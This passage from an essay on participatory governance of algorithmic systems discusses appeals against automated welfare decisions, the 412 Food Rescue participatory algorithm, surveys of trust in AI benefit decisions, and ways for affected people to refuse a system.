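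Reviewers also make mistakes. If few appeals succeed, the original decisions may have been good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever the computer decided. A strict deadline makes them more likely to do that. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor could submit invented cases that contain a known error and count how many the reviewers correct. The agency should also keep paying existing claimants until the review is over, since a correct answer after 14 days may come too late for them to pay the rent.

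Narayanan thinks organisations resist human review more than they resist fixing statistical disparities because review costs money. He describes vendors who promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make every final decision. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 5% are appealed and each appeal takes two hours, it needs 1,000 hours of staff time a year for appeals. The agency could budget for those hours before signing a contract.

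Individual appeals also can't do everything Daniels and Sabin ask for. A reviewer can correct a file that lists the wrong address, but a claimant who thinks the program shouldn't consider addresses at all is objecting to the policy and needs somebody who can change it. The agency could promise to reconsider a rule publicly whenever, say, ten appeals in three months succeed for the same reason. That would identify rules that produce obvious mistakes, but not rules that reviewers apply correctly and claimants consider unjust.

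Health researchers have built an audit tool that draws on Daniels and Sabin. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (Kieslich and Littlejohns, 2015) describes the tool, a questionnaire for the local bodies that bought health care in England. It covers eight values, including transparency, participation and fairness. For transparency, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how sure they are that the organisation can show that it gives understandable and accessible reasons.

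A confident official could award top marks without producing any documents, so the scores need checking against records or against the answers of outsiders, who can also use the tool. Kieslich and Littlejohns planned to compare the scores with interviews, because they knew of no study of whether the people affected think well of organisations that meet the conditions. They expected some organisations to meet the conditions and still be distrusted, for instance because of old local alliances. That wouldn't refute Daniels and Sabin, whose claim is about normative legitimacy, but it would mean that an agency could adopt the conditions to win trust and still not get it.

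*Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* concludes that these committees can make decisions about scarce treatment more legitimate, but that a flawed consultation may give such decisions a misleading "stamp of approval" and make them less legitimate.

### Letting a charity's supporters write the rule

Lee and colleagues went beyond consulting people and had them build an algorithm themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose which organisation got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

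The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, its volunteers, donors and recipient organisations.

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
2. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the whole process, ten chose the program's model of their views and five chose their own rule.
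3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. With three options, a model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. The recipients with the most points go to the top of the list.
4. A member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without making journeys less efficient. Participants said that the charity's openness to different groups increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can specify a workable rule and that a fairer rule needn't be less efficient, although a test on old records can't show how volunteers would respond to the new routes.

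The answers depended partly on how the researchers asked. One staff member gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote a rule, but more to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model built from her comparisons. This is consistent with Lindblom's view, but it also gives whoever chooses the method of asking some influence over which values are recorded.

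The participants had unequal votes. Nearly all thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the average of their proposals gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food, though she still called the algorithm fair.

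The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how donations reach them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. On Arnstein's ladder, the recipient organisations were somewhere near partnership, while the clients were below the third rung. A requirement that "stakeholders take part in the design" would have hidden this difference. Such a requirement needs to specify which stakeholders take part and how much power they have.

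### Unpaid work and cover

Mona Sloane and colleagues have objected that participation in building AI can become unpaid work, or a cover for what an organisation already wanted to do. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that institutions may ignore public input, misuse it or treat it as permission for bad outcomes.

Paying people is a simple remedy for the first problem. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour for several sessions spread over a year, but eight of the 23 participants still dropped out when their jobs or schedules changed. Arnstein found residents who attended three to five meetings a week, and most of these residents did not know they could claim for babysitting and transport.

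It is harder to prevent an agency from using consultation as cover for decisions it has already made. A rule could require the agency to list which decisions are still open before it consults anyone, and to publish what changed afterwards. An auditor could then check whether the consultation had changed anything substantial. However, an agency might include an outrageous proposal that it always planned to withdraw, and the withdrawal would count as a success if the auditor only counted changes.

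### The people who are easiest to outvote

Surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain by Mengchen Dong and colleagues suggest that designers cannot avoid all this by imagining themselves in a claimant's place. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), respondents could have a human official decide a benefits claim after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, or have an AI decide sooner with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal.

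Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for a quicker answer, but people receiving benefits were significantly more reluctant. The researchers also asked each group to answer as if they belonged to the other. Those who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even in a British survey that paid a bonus for accurate guesses. Recipients understood the other group better. Goodwill and effort are therefore a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

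Some of the British respondents learned that they could appeal to a human official. This raised trust only slightly and did little to change their view of using AI. The appeal was hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how people would feel about a real one that got their money back. Appeals can also correct mistakes whether or not anybody trusts the system, which is a better reason for an agency to offer them than making people like its software.

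The surveys show how a majority result can hide a minority's objections. About 20% of the American sample received benefits. If, hypothetically, 70% of the others and 30% of recipients favoured the AI, a vote of the whole sample would approve it by 62% to 38%, against the wishes of most of the people it would judge. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against designing such systems around what the majority wants.

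Requiring each group to approve the system separately would prevent this, but it would also give each group a veto, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a group. Wong appeals to the principle that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. The people affected by a program that scores defendants include future victims of crime, but the principle doesn't determine how many votes they and the defendants should each have.

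Open meetings have the opposite problem, because a small group can dominate them. Narayanan warns that the most persistent and persuasive party may get its preferred goals built into an algorithm. In Model Cities, the residents who took part came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what unemployed or young people wanted. Drawing paid participants by lot from a list of claimants would help, at least for people already on the list.

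Participation and challenges to decisions take time. Feinstein and Walters report in *Valuing Administrative Democracy* a growing complaint that participatory procedures slow government down for too little benefit. Delay can itself be unfair when people are waiting for money or treatment. It makes sense to spend more time on a system that can stop somebody's income than on one that sorts the post, and to correct an obvious fault without waiting for the next meeting.

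### Writing down a refusal

Kersing reports in *The Digital Welfare State* that Mrs. Ceylan, a benefit recipient, spoke to a committee of Rotterdam's municipality in December 2021. She wanted citizens to have access to everything the city records about them, and she said that the physical and digital checks on claimants "just need to stop because it's all too much". An engineer could turn the first demand into a requirement in a few minutes, but the second has no obvious place in a list of what a system must do.

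A requirement not to use a system isn't hard to state, though. "The city does not use computer scores to choose which claimants to investigate" is easier to test than any parity measure. But a team hired to build the scoring system has no authority to accept that requirement, and usually starts work after somebody else has decided to go ahead. Wong's proposal also begins after that decision. He sets aside the question of which uses of algorithms are permissible, and notes that trying to make algorithms fair presupposes that some uses are.

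The option to refuse a system therefore has to come earlier in the process. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its risk framework, already asks organisations to decide whether to proceed, and they want auditors to ask what would happen without automation. A city could forbid development until a named official has published every objection to building the system, a reply to each, and a comparison with not building it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, only encourages affected groups to take part in impact assessments "where appropriate".

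Such a record would make a refusal harder to ignore, but the official could respond to it and still go ahead. To someone who thinks the system is wrong in principle, that is just consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Only a veto would make the refusal binding. The case for a veto is strongest when nearly all the burdens fall on the people refusing, and weaker when it would deprive others of something important, such as a fast decision for claimants who want one.

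People who refuse a program may also be left with officials who treat them no better. Mrs. Ceylan had thought of that, since her demand covered the home visits too.
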